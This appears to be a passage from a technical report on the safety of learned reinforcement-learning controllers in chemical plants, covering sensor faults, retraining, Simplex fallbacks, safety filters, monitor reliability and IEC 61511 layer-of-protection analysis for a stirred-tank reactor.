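A policy without a running total of the error can do much worse. Suppose it opens the valve by 5 percentage points for each degree above 80 °C, like the PID loop's proportional term, and that the jacket temperature falls evenly from 60 °C to 40 °C as the valve goes from 40% to fully open. If fouling cuts heat transfer by 10%, the tank settles at about 82.2 °C. If fouling cuts it by 20%, heat production exceeds cooling at every temperature and the tank heats up until the trip acts. With the same 20% loss, the PID loop would hold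 80 °C with the valve at 55%. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the policy the accumulated error as an input, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) does.

Accumulated error can cause wind-up, in which the integral term keeps growing while a valve is stuck or fully open, without any effect on the process. The controller then often overshoots and is slow to respond to an error in the opposite direction (Nian, 2020, *Machine Learning for Industrial Processes*).

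A valve that sticks slightly also causes problems for PID control. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020), a loop tuned only for the process oscillates, because the integral term builds up until it overcomes the friction and then pushes the valve too far. In *Improving a Proportional Integral Controller with Reinforcement Learning*, Daoudi, Mavkov and colleagues (2024) used learning to improve a carefully tuned PI controller (PID without the derivative term) on three real throttle valves whose response depended on the direction of travel. The learned controller beat PI alone in every test. But it learned from the valves as they were at the time, and friction changes with wear and maintenance.

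### Experiments with bad sensors, delay and wear

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, tested a learned controller for air conditioning in a simulated Californian August. It had to keep the rooms between 19 and 24 °C. In each simulated minute, with a set probability, they replaced the temperature reading with a random number between 10 and 40 °C. The violation rate in a building with a single zone rose steeply:

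| Readings replaced | 0% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.08% | 1.18% | 3.59% | 11.19% |
| Policy with sensor check | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The sensor check uses two more neural networks. One predicts the current temperature from recent readings and control actions, and the other selects either that prediction or the actual reading. The check worked less well when each fault lasted five minutes. In the worst zone of a four-zone building, it cut violations from 43% to 18%.

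In the same building, with 80% of readings replaced and no sensor check, one zone was outside its limits 60% of the time, while the energy cost fell by 27%. The controller would have appeared to improve if judged by energy cost alone.

These faults are also easy to spot. A thermometer reading that jumps from 22 to 38 °C in a minute is obviously wrong. Drift of a tenth of a degree a month is harder to spot because each reading is close to the ones before it. Xu and colleagues did not test slow drift, although they cite a finding that bias and drift account for over a quarter of faults in one common type of ventilation unit. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a check that predicts each sensor's reading from other sensors' readings at the same moment. This check could detect drift, but only where the plant has redundant sensors.

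Montana and colleagues trained their submarine cooling policy with temperature errors of 1 K, choosing each error to make the best action as uncertain as possible. After the initial transient, the policy kept the temperature below its limit with errors of up to 4 K, but not larger. Training with random errors gave a more cautious policy that ran fewer heaters near the limit.

Montana and colleagues also approximated the policy with a decision tree and found that it turned on all eight heaters when the two halves of the loop had very different temperatures. They consider this arguably harmless, because physics prevents such differences. But if a thermometer on one side of a hot loop failed and suddenly read far too low, the policy might respond with full heating.

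In simulation, Wafi trained a policy to control a process with a time constant of 156 seconds and no delay, then froze the policy and added delays of 5 to 300 seconds. The policy worked with delays of up to about 20 seconds, an eighth of the time constant, and did worse with longer ones. The PID controller and a linear quadratic regulator (a classical optimal design) also deteriorated, and both became unstable at 300 seconds. A policy trained without delay is therefore a poor choice for a tank with a delay of several minutes, though long delays are hard for any controller.

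A Smith predictor reduces the problem by running a model alongside the process. The controller receives

y_f = y − yₙ + y₀

where y is the measurement, yₙ is the model's output with the delay and y₀ is its output without it. If the model is perfect, y and yₙ cancel and the controller responds to a process without delay. Wafi found similar tracking across the delays tested with the predictor, even on an unstable version of the process.

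For linear controllers on processes that are stable without control, Wafi also derives how far the assumed delay may be from the actual delay. If the loop would have a time constant of five minutes without delay, it tolerates any error below five minutes. A predictor set to four minutes would then cover the stirred tank's range of three to six minutes. But the proof does not apply to the tank, because its policy is a neural network and its temperature drifts away from 80 °C when the valve does not move. Evidence for the tank would have to come from tests.

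Some learned controllers tolerate wear better than conventional ones. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the assumed severity of pump degradation by up to 30% in either direction without retraining the controller. In the harder of two scenarios, the learned controller's tracking error grew by at most 3.15%, compared with 11.58% for a PI controller with feed-forward correction.

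Nian trained a policy specifically to handle faults. In a simulated distillation column that separates methanol from water, the valve returning condensed liquid to the column stuck just as operators changed the target purity from 100% to 90%. Without intervention, purity would have stayed at 76%. The policy used the steam valve, which still worked, to reach the target within an hour.

In a further test, the policy recovered in 42 minutes, while an MPC controller with a perfect model took 46. An MPC controller whose model was 5% wrong never recovered, whereas the policy did so despite having trained on that same wrong model. Nian notes that MPC can correct such model errors in service, but the version tested apparently did not, so the comparison somewhat overstates the policy's advantage.

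The 42 minutes also start at the policy's first corrective action, so they exclude the time needed to detect the fault. To avoid false alarms, Nian's detector flagged a fault only after ten abnormal points in a row. If it received one point at each four-minute controller step, detection took about 40 minutes. That delay may be acceptable when methanol is off target, but the stirred tank would overheat long before then.

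### Retraining as a modification

When the plant has moved too far from the conditions of training, engineers can retrain the policy on new data or an updated simulator. Retraining replaces the rule that sets the valve, and the new policy may be worse than the old one. Gu ran 50 iterations of the one algorithm that could find an accurate and efficient policy for a simulated industrial problem, and only the best iterations produced such a policy.

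A network trained further on summer data can also lose what it learned about winter, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A new version therefore needs tests under old conditions as well as those that prompted the retraining. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting by training three kinds of algorithm on four parking layouts, one after another. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found little research on keeping such continued learning safe.

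Other changes to the plant call for new tests too, even if nobody touches the policy:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Policy retrained | All simulated episodes, the monitor's catch rate and a period in parallel; plant hours restart at zero |
| Cooling jacket cleaned | Stability of the loop |
| Thermometer recalibrated | The policy's response to the sudden shift in readings |
| Feed outside the operating domain | All simulated episodes, with a new domain |
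| Monitor's threshold moved | Missed failures and false alarms |
| Fallback PID loop retuned | Whether it can still recover the tank from the switching point |

Maintenance can disturb a controller as much as wear does. At the cooling plants run by Luo and colleagues, cleaning a heat exchanger immediately raised a chiller's efficiency, and recalibrating a sensor immediately shifted its readings.

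A policy that keeps learning in service changes at every update. Repeating the full simulated test every night is feasible for the stirred tank, but adaptation in the plant itself may be slow. Nian's policy needed 90,000 steps to adapt when its target moved from the top product to the bottom one, which would take about two months at one step a minute. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a network on plant data while a PI controller carries out the network's commands.

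Quick checks can reject a bad version before the slower tests begin. Luo and colleagues found that their early models predicted energy use well, but the predictions did not depend on the settings the controller was supposed to choose. They wrote a few dozen tests from engineering knowledge, such as how energy use should change when one chiller runs instead of two at low load. They then used the average mismatch on these tests as their main criterion for releasing a new model. A similar test for the stirred tank might require that a higher temperature never leads to a smaller valve opening, other readings being equal. Such tests provide little information about rare failures, but they take seconds to run.

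Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, reduce the risk at the start of learning. Their network begins as an exact copy of a linear MPC controller that the engineers already know. They add nodes in pairs with opposite weights, which cancel out until training changes them. Later updates are supposed to do no worse than the original controller, though Braniff and Tian offer only "heuristic confidence" of this. That expectation also concerns the total value of the control objective, which a rare failure barely changes.

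Version control for a policy should cover its weights, the training program, the simulator, the reward, the random seed, the scaling and units of every input, and the monitor's settings. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose readings were in different units from the limits meant to apply to them, an error that nobody could detect from the weights alone.

Rollback, or restoring an earlier version of the controller, is safe only if that version still suits the plant. If engineers cleaned the jacket after retiring version 3, that version was tested on a tank that behaved differently. It is usually better to switch to the standby PID loop first, and the engineers can then check whether version 3 is still suitable.

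Before a new version takes over, it can run in shadow mode alongside the old one. At one reading per minute, thirty days give 43,200 pairs of valve positions to compare. The largest differences deserve more attention than the average, because two versions can agree to within a point nearly all month and still differ by 60 points on one hot afternoon.

### A fallback controller and when to switch to it

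Retraining takes days or weeks, but an overheating tank needs a response in minutes. The Simplex architecture provides one. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a roughly 20-year-old software architecture for process control. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple controller that is verified, and a monitor that switches between them. In the stirred tank, these are the policy, the standby PID loop and an automatic check. Simplex acts on a policy that is already running, whereas DEPLOY-RL's abstention prevents a doubtful policy from entering service.

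A fallback can be simpler than a full controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, whose fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The equivalent for the tank would be to open the cooling valve fully.

The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the process within its limits from then on. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the process can move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the process leaves the smaller region. The tank also needs an allowance for dead time and thermometer error:

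switching temperature = limit − r(d + Δ) − b

Here r is the heating rate, d the dead time, Δ the time between checks and b the thermometer error. If the tank heats at 1 °C a minute, with six minutes of dead time, one minute between checks and an error of 0.5 °C, the monitor must switch at 90 − 7 − 0.5 = 82.5 °C. A real calculation would add a margin, because cold water doesn't stop the heating at once.

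The limit in this formula depends on the condition of the plant. An engineer who used the clean jacket's point of no return, about 94 °C, would switch at 86.5 °C. With the jacket 20% fouled, the tank would then warm by seven degrees before the cooling took effect and pass the point of no return, which fouling lowers to 90 °C.

If the policy shuts the valve and the tank heats at 2 °C a minute, the formula gives a threshold of 75.5 °C, which is below the setpoint, so no temperature threshold can both allow normal operation and leave time to recover. To prevent this failure, the monitor has to check the valve command before it takes effect.

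### Transferring control without a jump

A standby PID loop keeps calculating while the policy controls the valve. If the policy runs the tank 0.5 °C above the setpoint for a day, the loop's integral term grows by 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,440 = 144 percentage points. If the loop then took over, it would open the valve fully and could overcool a healthy reactor. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the integral term so that the loop's output matches the actual valve position, or by using a form of PID that calculates only changes from the current position. Both methods keep the valve from jumping when the controller changes, which engineers call bumpless transfer.

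Bumpless transfer suits a planned handover but can be harmful in an emergency. Suppose the policy has left the valve 30% open with the tank at 83 °C. A PID loop with an empty integral term would open the valve to 55%. After a bumpless transfer, the loop starts at 30% and, while the error stays at 3 °C, opens the valve by only 0.6 percentage points a minute, so it takes 42 minutes to reach 55%. A monitor that detects a dangerous action should first open the valve fully, then hand over to the PID loop once the temperature is falling.

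Switching back to the policy also requires a rule. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows it once the system is safe and stable. If the monitor returned control as soon as the tank fell below 82.5 °C, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes. It would be sensible to require that the tank stay between 78 and 82 °C for an hour first.

### Filters that correct an action

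Simplex replaces the policy entirely for a time. A safety filter stays between the policy and the valve and changes individual actions only as much as necessary. One common type uses a barrier function, a quantity that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the tank it could be h = 90 − T, where T is the temperature. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh, or equivalently dT/dt ≤ α(90 − T)

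With α at 0.1 per minute, the tank may heat at up to 1 °C a minute at 80 °C, but only 0.2 °C a minute at 88 °C. If the policy's valve opening would break this rule, the filter applies the closest opening that satisfies it.

The rule is quick to calculate, but it uses only the present rate of heating. With several minutes of dead time, the valve cannot change that rate soon enough. *SAFTER* (2026) therefore also checks whether a backup controller could keep the system safe over a future period and bring it to a state where it can remain safe.

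Predictive safety filters work in a similar way. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains, the filter leaves an action unchanged if a safe backup path exists afterwards, and otherwise adjusts it as little as possible. A simpler version, model predictive shielding, simulates one fixed backup and switches to it if the check fails. In the stirred tank, the shield would simulate the policy's proposed valve opening for one minute, followed by an hour of full cooling. If the temperature stayed below 90 °C and the tank ended in a state the PID loop could hold, the policy's action would go ahead. If not, the shield would immediately apply full cooling, which the check a minute earlier had found safe.

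A third approach, reachability analysis, computes the whole safe region in advance, so the filter only looks up a value while the plant runs.

According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), backup-based filters share a weakness because they evaluate the policy only by what the backup could do next. They may therefore block a move that the policy itself would have corrected in time. Allowing an unsafe move is the more dangerous error. If the filter's model is based on a clean jacket, the filter will allow moves from which a fouled tank cannot recover. Running the check with the worst plausible heat transfer avoids this, but the filter then intervenes more often.

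Luo and colleagues built a similar margin into their cooling controller. It used several neural networks to predict each temperature or other quantity that had a limit, and added a multiple of the spread in their predictions to the average before comparing it with the limit. This helps when the predictions differ, but networks trained on data from the same miscalibrated sensor may all make the same error.

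### How good the monitor has to be

A policy that fails in 5% of eight-hour episodes has about 56 bad episodes a year. If a monitor catches 99% of them in time and the fallback always recovers the tank, 0.56 a year remain, or one about every 21 months. HSE's figure of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows 0.088 a year, so the monitor would have to catch

1 − 0.088/56 = 99.84%

To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch about 1,900 bad episodes in a row. At 56 bad episodes a year, that takes 34 years, as long as it would take to show a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a controller without a monitor. The times match because in both cases the plant has to run that long without a dangerous failure getting through.

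A monitor makes the target easier to reach, but it does not speed up the collection of evidence from the plant. Testing the monitor takes fewer episodes in simulation, where engineers can create bad episodes on purpose. They can restart the simulator just before known failures, or use early, poor versions of the policy, and collect 1,900 bad episodes without running the 38,000 ordinary episodes otherwise needed to produce them. The measured catch rate is valid only for that mixture of failures. A monitor that catches every slow temperature rise may miss every sudden valve closure, so the mixture has to match the failures that the finished policy produces.

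The fallback can fail as well. If the monitor catches a share c of bad episodes and the fallback fails to recover a share f of those, the combined failure rate is

λ × [(1 − c) + c·f]

where λ is the policy's own rate. With f at 0.1%, the monitor has to catch 99.94% to meet the target. Improving the policy eases both requirements. If it had only five bad episodes a year, a monitor and fallback that together dealt with 98.3% of them would be enough.

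### Failures that the policy and monitor share

All these figures hold only if the monitor works as well during the policy's failures as at other times. A single fault that both causes the policy to fail and impairs the monitor is a common-cause failure. For example, if the thermometer used by the policy reads 10 °C low, a monitor set to 82.5 °C and using the same thermometer will not act until the tank is at 92.5 °C.

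If β is the share of bad episodes with such a common cause, the rate that gets past the monitor is

λ × [β + (1 − β)(1 − c)]

With β at 2% and c at 99.84%, this comes to 1.2 a year, nearly 14 times the target. More than 90% of that comes from the common cause, so even a perfect monitor would reduce it only slightly. To meet the target, fewer than one bad episode in 640 could have a shared cause, which means a β below 0.16%. The 2% is an invented figure, but a plant whose policy and monitor share a thermometer would need good evidence to claim a β that low.

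*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the fallback controller and monitor run correctly. If all three share a computer, one crash can stop them all.

Duplicating the same design does not remove this weakness. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, so that fewer faults affect both. For the tank, the monitor could use a second thermometer of another make, or a copy of the trip thermometer's signal if the trip stays independent as IEC 61511 requires. It could also estimate heat production from the cooling water's flow and temperatures, which would reveal a reaction speeding up even if every thermometer in the vessel were wrong.

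Shared assumptions are harder to spot than shared equipment. If the simulator that trained the policy also supplies the filter's model, a side reaction left out of the simulator will be missing from both the policy's training and the filter's model. Similarly, two thermometers calibrated against the same faulty reference can show the same wrong temperature.

### False alarms and operators out of practice

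A more sensitive monitor misses fewer failures but interrupts the policy more often. If it wrongly rejects the policy in one check in 1,000, a check every minute gives about 526 false alarms a year, compared with 56 real alarms. Nine in ten takeovers would be unnecessary. If each takeover lasted an hour, the PID loop would run the tank for about 580 hours a year, and operators might soon want to turn the monitor off.

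Requiring two bad checks in a row would reduce the false alarms to about one every two years if errors in successive minutes are independent. It would also delay the switch by a minute, so the switching temperature would have to be a degree lower. Nian's rule of ten in a row would delay the switch by nine minutes, which is too long for the tank. Noisy minutes often follow one another, however, so engineers should measure the false alarm rate on plant records, with the monitor connected but unable to trigger the switch.

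Filters can also chatter, rapidly alternating between correcting actions and leaving them alone. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives chattering as one reason to prefer Simplex where computing power is limited.

Operators can catch some of the failures that the monitor misses. If the monitor leaves 0.56 bad episodes a year and operators deal with nine in ten of those, as HSE typically assumes, 0.056 a year remain and the tank meets the target. If operators are out of practice and fail twice as often, 0.112 remain and the tank misses the target. Both figures assume that operators have time to act and can see something the monitor cannot, which is not the case if both rely on the same faulty thermometer.

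Operators are likely to lose practice where a policy works well. At the column in Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year. With the learned controller in charge, they may go months without making an adjustment, and the next one they have to make will probably be during an upset. There are no good figures for how quickly this skill fades in plants with learned controllers. Simulator drills and scheduled shifts under manual control can help to preserve it. The manual shifts would also exercise the fallback, which might otherwise stand idle for months with an unnoticed fault.

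## Process-safety standards and the learned controller as a cause of accidents

Monitors, fallback controllers and operators can correct many of a policy's bad decisions before the stirred tank overheats. The trip has to handle the rest, and how reliable it must be depends on how often it is needed. IEC 61511 sets the rules for calculating the required reliability. Most of its requirements concern the safety instrumented system (SIS), and it covers the basic process control system (BPCS) mainly as a system whose failure can start an accident.

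A learned controller that moves the cooling valve is part of the BPCS, even if it runs on its own computer. The first edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, defines the BPCS as any system that responds to signals from the process and makes the process operate as desired, but does not perform a safety function at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 or above.

### Safety integrity levels and the limits on ordinary control

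The standard has one scale of SILs for safety functions that act rarely and another for those that act often or all the time:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
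| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD. A trip with a PFD of 0.05 misses one demand in 20, so it reduces the frequency of accidents by a factor of 20.

Two limits keep an ordinary control system (BPCS) outside these bands. When the BPCS is considered as a cause of accidents, the frequency of its dangerous failures "shall not be assumed to be less than" 10⁻⁵ per hour, in the current wording that Ed Marszal reads out in a Kenexis podcast. That is about 0.09 a year, which most companies round to 0.1. The other limit applies when the BPCS also protects the plant, for example by cutting the feed at high temperature. According to Kenexis, the plant may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for such a function. The first edition required a factor below 10.

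Both limits are at the edge of SIL 1. IEC (2003), in its guidance on the first edition, explains that a claimed failure rate below 10⁻⁵ would fall within the SIL table, and that the limit is meant to prevent high confidence in systems that do not meet the standard. IEC therefore justifies the figure by where the SIL 1 band begins, rather than by a count of failures in real plants.

HSE also regards a control system as safety-related if the plant claims a rate below the same boundary, 10⁻⁵ per hour, to show that a risk is tolerable. Suppose the reactor's owner claims that the policy overheats the tank only once in 100 years, and uses this to justify a cheaper trip. That rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band, so the owner would have to design, test and maintain the policy as a SIL 1 function.

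*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, rules out claiming a failure rate below the limit, even where past performance appears to support one, unless the whole system complies with the standard. A supplier can still advertise a lower rate without making the policy safety-related, as long as the plant's safety calculation does not rely on that rate.

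None of this changed in 2026, although the IEC reissued the IEC 61511 series that February (IEC, 2026). The new issue bundles five existing documents dated between 2016 and 2020, the same five as in the earlier bundle (IEC, 2024). The second edition, from 2016 with an amendment from 2017, is still current. According to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61511?*, a third edition is under consideration. The association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a new edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508.

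### Layer of protection analysis for the reactor

Engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how good a trip has to be. A team chooses one accident, lists the events that could start it and estimates how often each occurs. It then multiplies each frequency by the probability that all the protections fail. In slightly simplified form, the equation in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* is

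accident frequency = Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ × PFDᵢ₁ × PFDᵢ₂ × …

Here fᵢ is the frequency of cause i, and Pᵢ is the probability that any other conditions needed for the accident are present, such as someone standing nearby. The PFDs are those of the protection layers that act against that cause. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, the plant needs more protection.

For the stirred tank, let the accident be a burst vessel, with a tolerable frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 20,000 years. The relief device has a PFD of 0.01. To keep the example simple, the controller is the only cause and P is 1. If the controller causes f dangerous excursions a year, the trip needs

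PFD = 5 × 10⁻⁵ / (f × 0.01) = 0.005/f

| Dangerous excursions per year | What the trip needs | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | PFD of 0.05 | SIL 1 |
| 1 | PFD of 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 10 | The formula no longer applies | See below |

The trip described earlier, with a hidden-fault rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, has a PFD of 0.0044. This is low enough for a controller that causes one excursion a year.

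At ten excursions a year, the formula gives a PFD of 0.0005, but this figure is meaningless because an average PFD is useful only when a technician usually finds a fault in the trip before the next demand. With ten demands a year, a demand follows a fault after about five weeks on average, usually long before the yearly test. Multiplying ten demands a year by the trip's average PFD of 0.0044 predicts that the trip will fail to act once in 23 years. But the trip breaks down only once in 114 years, and if technicians repair it each time it fails to act, it cannot fail on demand more often than it breaks down.

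A trip that faces more than one demand a year is in high-demand mode, so the per-hour column of the SIL table applies. The accident frequency can then be no higher than the trip's failure rate multiplied by the PFD of the relief device. To meet the target, the trip may fail at most 0.005 times a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is SIL 2 on the hourly scale. The existing trip fails nearly twice as often, so it no longer meets the target. IEC warns against using the demand rate or the test interval to convert the hourly figure back into a PFD, because the resulting trip may be too weak.

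A real LOPA adds up the frequencies of all the causes. If the cooling-water supply fails 0.1 times a year and operators make a dangerous charging error 0.05 times a year, a controller that contributes 0.1 a year brings the total to 0.25, and the trip needs a PFD of 0.02. If the controller contributes 1 a year, the total is 1.15 and the trip is in high-demand mode. Teams often miss causes. A review of actual LOPAs for HSE, cited in the fuel-storage guidance, found that their lists of causes were incomplete, which might have led them to underestimate the demands on the protection.

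### Why a good trip does not excuse a poor controller

In high-demand mode, the failure rate that the trip must meet no longer depends on the controller. It is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for both 10 and 100 excursions a year. One very good trip could therefore meet the requirement with almost any policy. However, an independent trip limits the consequences of a poor controller only for the accidents it can stop, so accepting a poor policy on this basis would be a mistake.

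The fuel-storage guidance requires a protection layer to be effective, which includes acting in time. The stirred tank's trip acts at 95 °C, so it does not respond while unreacted feed builds up at 65 °C. Once that feed starts to react, stopping the flow no longer helps. For that sequence, the trip's real PFD might be close to 1, whatever its SIL.

Every trip also leads to a shutdown and a restart, and IEC lists both among the situations that can place new demands on a safety system. A policy that trips the reactor ten times a year causes ten additional restarts. The LOPA for the burst vessel does not include the risks of these restarts unless somebody adds them.

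The law may also require a better controller even when the accident frequency is satisfactory. In Britain, the fuel-storage guidance classes a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year for a single fatal accident as "tolerable if ALARP", meaning that the operator must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The operator has to keep adding measures until their cost is out of proportion to the improvement in safety. If a tighter limit on valve movements would halve the number of excursions at little cost, the operator should add it even when the trip is strong.

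### Independence and credit for other layers

LOPA multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. The most obvious way to lose that independence is to share instruments between the controller and the trip. Suppose an engineer gives the policy the trip's thermometer as an extra input to improve control. If that thermometer starts to read far too low once in 100 years, the policy overheats the tank and the trip does not activate, because both use the same false reading. Only the relief device can then prevent an accident, and its probability of failure is 0.01, so the accident frequency from this fault alone is 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴ a year. This is twice the tolerable frequency, and no improvement to the rest of the trip would reduce it.

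The first edition prohibits this kind of sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. It allows the SIS to pass information to the BPCS if this cannot compromise safety, so the plant can still use the trip's thermometer to record failures. But if the monitor also relies on that thermometer, the plant cannot count the monitor and the trip as separate protections against a thermometer fault.

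Separate instruments can also fail together. In Kenexis, Marszal describes two flow transmitters with their own connections to the same pipe, where the process fluid can plug both connections at the same time. In the stirred tank, a layer of polymer could insulate both thermometers and delay their readings. Using thermometers from different manufacturers would not help much if both sit in the same kind of pocket in the vessel wall.

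The second edition also lets a plant credit at most two protection layers that run through the BPCS in one sequence of events, and only one if a BPCS failure started the sequence. Marszal's example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow controller fails and the flow drops, the control system may turn the burner down to a minimum flame and may also sound an alarm so that an operator can act. The plant cannot credit both responses. It may not be able to credit even the automatic one, because that often uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

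For the stirred tank, the plant may therefore credit either the monitor's switch to the standby PID loop or an operator's response to a BPCS alarm, but not both. The PID loop gets no credit when the thermometer or valve it shares with the policy fails. It can get credit when the policy makes a bad decision with working equipment, provided that neither the monitor nor the loop depends on whatever caused that decision. A second copy of the policy on a backup computer gets no credit, because it would make the same decision. Under the standard, a backup on standby does not count as independent even for conventional controllers.

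The cap of 10 greatly reduces the credit a plant can claim for a monitor. The monitor from the earlier example catches 99.84% of 56 bad episodes a year, a reduction by a factor of more than 600, but the plant may claim a factor of only 10 unless it designs the monitor to the standard. In the LOPA, a factor of 10 leaves 5.6 demands a year on the trip.

The plant might do better to treat the policy, monitor and standby loop as one control system, since the fuel-storage guidance applies the 10⁻⁵ limit to the control system as a whole. If the plant could show that this combined system fails dangerously no more than 0.1 times a year, it could use that figure in the LOPA, provided it claimed no further credit for the monitor. This approach looks legitimate, but the evidence has to cover the combined system, including faults that affect all its parts.

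Claiming the factor of 10 also brings obligations. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for a clear specification, periodic tests for hidden faults and controlled access to the software, even for functions below SIL 1. A technician could test the monitor by feeding it a false high reading and checking that the PID loop takes over.

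### May a plant assume 10⁻⁵ for a learned policy?

Most LOPA teams take a failure rate of 0.1 a year for every control loop from a company standard, rather than estimating the rate for each loop. A team may well use the same number when the drawing shows a learned controller.

This view has some merit. The clause doesn't distinguish between controllers by how their rules were produced, and Marszal considers its figure of 0.1 failures a year very pessimistic. He points out that a small plant with 100 loops would have ten loop failures a year at that rate, and suggests that 0.1 may correspond to 90% or even 99% confidence. The figure also covers the sensor and the valve, which a learned controller shares with the PID loop it replaces. If the conventional loop fails once in 50 years, the learned policy could add failures at several times that rate and the total would still be within 0.1 a year.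 A policy that only moves setpoints within narrow limits can cause even less harm.

But the clause only limits the rate a plant may assume, without establishing that any controller achieves it. The fuel-storage guidance states that a control system may perform worse than 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that the plant should justify its figure, if possible with actual performance data. Marszal's confidence that 0.1 is pessimistic comes from long experience with conventional loops, which does not show how often a neural network closes a valve at the wrong moment. The evidence on learned policies above gives no reason for similar confidence. Ten of the twelve robot policies failed to meet even a threshold of 5% per episode, and four failure-free years at Yokkaichi would not be enough to show a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

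The allowance for sensors and valves also lowers the failure rate permitted for the policy. If the thermometer and valve together cause 0.05 dangerous failures a year, the policy can cause no more than 0.038 a year, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, to keep the whole loop at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 700,000 failure-free hours instead of 300,000. The policy might meet the 10⁻⁵ limit in a simulation with perfect instruments while the actual loop does not.

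The case against assuming 0.1 failures a year is stronger. A plant should enter an upper confidence bound on the policy's failure rate and add the hardware's failure rate. This is more cautious than using a best estimate, but no more cautious than using the generic figure if Marszal is right about that figure's confidence level. Simulated tests can support a low bound only as far as the plant trusts the simulator. The plant's own operating record will not help much at first, because one year without a failure gives an upper bound of three failures a year, which is already high enough to put the trip in high-demand mode.

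For the stirred tank, the simplest answer is to improve the trip until its dangerous failure rate is below 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The burst-vessel calculation then works for any number of excursions that the trip can stop, so it no longer depends on an uncertain estimate of the policy's failure rate. This requires less than a twofold improvement, which a second shut-off valve on the feed might provide. The plant would still have to count the excursions and try to reduce them.

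### One policy on many valves

In a conventional plant, separate loops usually fail for separate reasons, and LOPA teams assume this. Suppose one PID loop controls the reactor's cooling and another its feed. Each fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, and operators take eight hours to correct a failure. The failures will overlap about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 55,000 years, so a team can reasonably consider them one at a time.

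A single policy that sets both valves can close the cooling valve and open the feed valve in the same minute. If it fails 0.1 times a year and 5% of its failures affect both valves, this happens 0.005 times a year, about 270 times as often as with separate loops. The trip may be too slow when both happen together. If emergency cooling takes two minutes to stop a temperature rise, a tank that heats at 1 °C a minute peaks at 97 °C, but one that heats at 3 °C a minute peaks at 101 °C. A relief device sized for the loss of cooling alone might also be too small.

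The problem grows with the number of valves. Twenty valves form 190 pairs, and a hazard study that examines each valve separately will miss dangerous combinations. If a policy runs several reactors that vent into the same relief pipe, a spell of warm cooling water could make it overheat all of them together. Where severe harm requires several things to go wrong at once, IEC recommends a fault tree, a diagram that traces how failures combine. Its example is relief pipes that cannot carry every release at the same time. For a learned policy, the tree needs a branch in which the policy causes all the bad valve movements.

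The 10⁻⁵ limit does not prevent this mistake, because IEC applies it to each hazard separately. A policy that could cause 20 different accidents might appear in 20 LOPAs, with a failure rate of 0.1 a year in each. That adds up to two failures a year, the same as for 20 separate loops, but the policy's failures may happen at the same time.

Engineers can restore some of the separation by limiting what the policy can do. For example, a rule in the conventional control system could prevent the feed valve from opening further while the cooling valve is closing. A simulated stress test should also count how often several valves move in a dangerous direction together, since a count of failures would not show how often this happens.

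### Management of change

Management of change is a plant's procedure for reviewing and approving a modification before making it. Marszal says plants generally do not apply it to ordinary control loops. An operator can put a loop into manual without review, which can be dangerous if a disturbance follows. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives this looser control of changes as a reason for the 10⁻⁵ limit. IEC notes that uncontrolled changes to the BPCS can increase the demands on the SIS.

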